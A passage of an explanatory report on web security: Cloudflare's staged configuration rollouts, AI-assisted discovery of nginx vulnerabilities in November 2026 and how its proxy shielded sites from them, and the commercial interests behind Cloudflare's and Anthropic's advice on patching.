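The outage came less than three weeks after the one caused by the oversized file in November. By spring 2026 Cloudflare had finished a programme to prevent a repeat. Most of its configuration changes now spread in stages, while software checks for problems and can reverse a change before it affects many customers.

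This doesn't fit well with Cloudflare's advice in May to send a fix everywhere "at the same moment", or with the 30 seconds it quoted in June for new firewall rules. Firewall rules may be an exception to the new system, or the 30 seconds may cover only the last stage of a release. Central control is probably the useful part of the advice. A team that can update every machine without waiting for dozens of other teams can still spread the release over an hour and stop if something breaks.

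### The nginx flaws of November 2026

React2Shell came before Mythos Preview. In November 2026 Cloudflare faced flaws that AI had helped to find, when researchers disclosed five serious vulnerabilities in nginx, open-source software that handles traffic for about a third of all websites. The worst had been there since 2015 and could let a stranger run code on a server.

The security company Xint found four of the five flaws with an automated harness. Otto (2026) reports in *It's NGINX's turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches* that a researcher ran the harness on about 50,000 lines of code and had serious findings after 90 minutes and a working exploit ten minutes later. Other teams found two of the flaws independently. An exploit built in 100 minutes would be ready before the fastest security team had finished a two-hour patch, and an attacker could start months before anyone announced the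 flaw.

Cloudflare's proxy protected against the worst nginx flaws without relying on a firewall rule. Cloudflare's *nginx2root* (2026) explains that an attacker has to send a carefully ordered series of low-level messages directly to the nginx server. The proxy ends the visitor's connection and opens a new one to the website's server, so the attacker's messages never reach nginx.

| Where the flaw is | What Cloudflare said about sites behind its proxy |
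|---|---|
| HTTP/2, a common way for browsers to connect to websites | Shielded |
| HTTP/2, when nginx passes requests to another server | Shielded |
| HTTP/3, a newer alternative to HTTP/2, when nginx passes requests to another server | Shielded |
| The part of nginx that looks up other servers' addresses | Depends on settings; update or disable the feature |
| The part of nginx that handles email | Depends on settings; update or disable the feature |

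Cloudflare's protection works only if nobody can reach the server except through Cloudflare. An attacker who learns the server's own address can bypass Cloudflare if the server accepts connections from anyone. Cloudflare told owners to install the patch whether or not they had this protection.

This is better evidence for Cloudflare's argument than React2Shell. The React rule worked only because somebody had warned Cloudflare about the flaw, but the proxy would have blocked these messages even from an attacker who had found the HTTP/2 flaw years before anyone else. However, this is evidence about only one type of flaw. The React attack arrived in an ordinary web request, which a proxy passes on unless something detects that it is dangerous.

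Cloudflare also needed to patch quickly. Parts of its own network still ran on a modified version of nginx, and it finished updating them before the flaws became public. Cloudflare did not make clear whether an attacker could have exploited the flaws there, which would have made the machines that shielded everyone else a target too. Most owners of nginx servers had no advance warning, so they could only start patching once attackers could also read about the flaws.

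Xint also found a flaw in the core of Linux. An attacker who could already run code through nginx could use it to take over the whole machine, even from inside a container. Containers keep programs separate from each other, and they are one of the defences companies rely on to limit an attack. No fix for the flaw existed on 18 November, so fast patching was not an option.

Nobody had reported real attacks using the nginx flaws by 19 November. One reason may be that the known exploit for the worst flaw is slow and conspicuous. It requires about 128 gigabytes of traffic, and nginx closes connections after an hour by default, so an attacker needs a connection of at least about 300 megabits per second to finish in time. The case therefore shows how Cloudflare's design should stop such an attack, but doesn't test it against a determined attacker.

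### Cloudflare's interest in the answer

Cloudflare sells most of what it recommends. It said so openly in June, telling customers that every layer in its post was available to them. At the end of September, Cloudflare's *Adaptive application security for the AI era* (2026) promoted a framework that connects finding risks with protecting running applications. The service Cloudflare opened to customers earlier that month also proposes patches, so the company now earns money from faster repair as well as from layers of defence.

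Anthropic has a similar interest in arguing for faster patching. It recommended shorter patch cycles in the same report in which it promoted Claude Security, which finds flaws and drafts fixes.

The general principle doesn't depend on either company. Anthropic referred readers to basic controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, public bodies that also recommend measures that help when a patch is late. Cloudflare said its principles apply to other companies' products too. It also told customers to patch in both cases, although a company interested only in selling firewalls might have let them believe the firewall was enough.

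Cloudflare writes less in its posts about the drawbacks of these layers. A company that puts all its traffic behind one supplier is affected by that supplier's outages, as many companies were in December 2025. A smaller company may benefit more from installing updates promptly and removing software it no longer uses than from buying several new layers.

Cloudflare also has not shown how much each layer helps. Its red team, employees who act as attackers, tests the defences continually and uses AI models that adapt when the firewall blocks them. When an attack gets through, the engineers close the gap and test again. Cloudflare published no results from these tests. The most useful result would be the share of attacks that each layer stopped while the application behind it was still unpatched.
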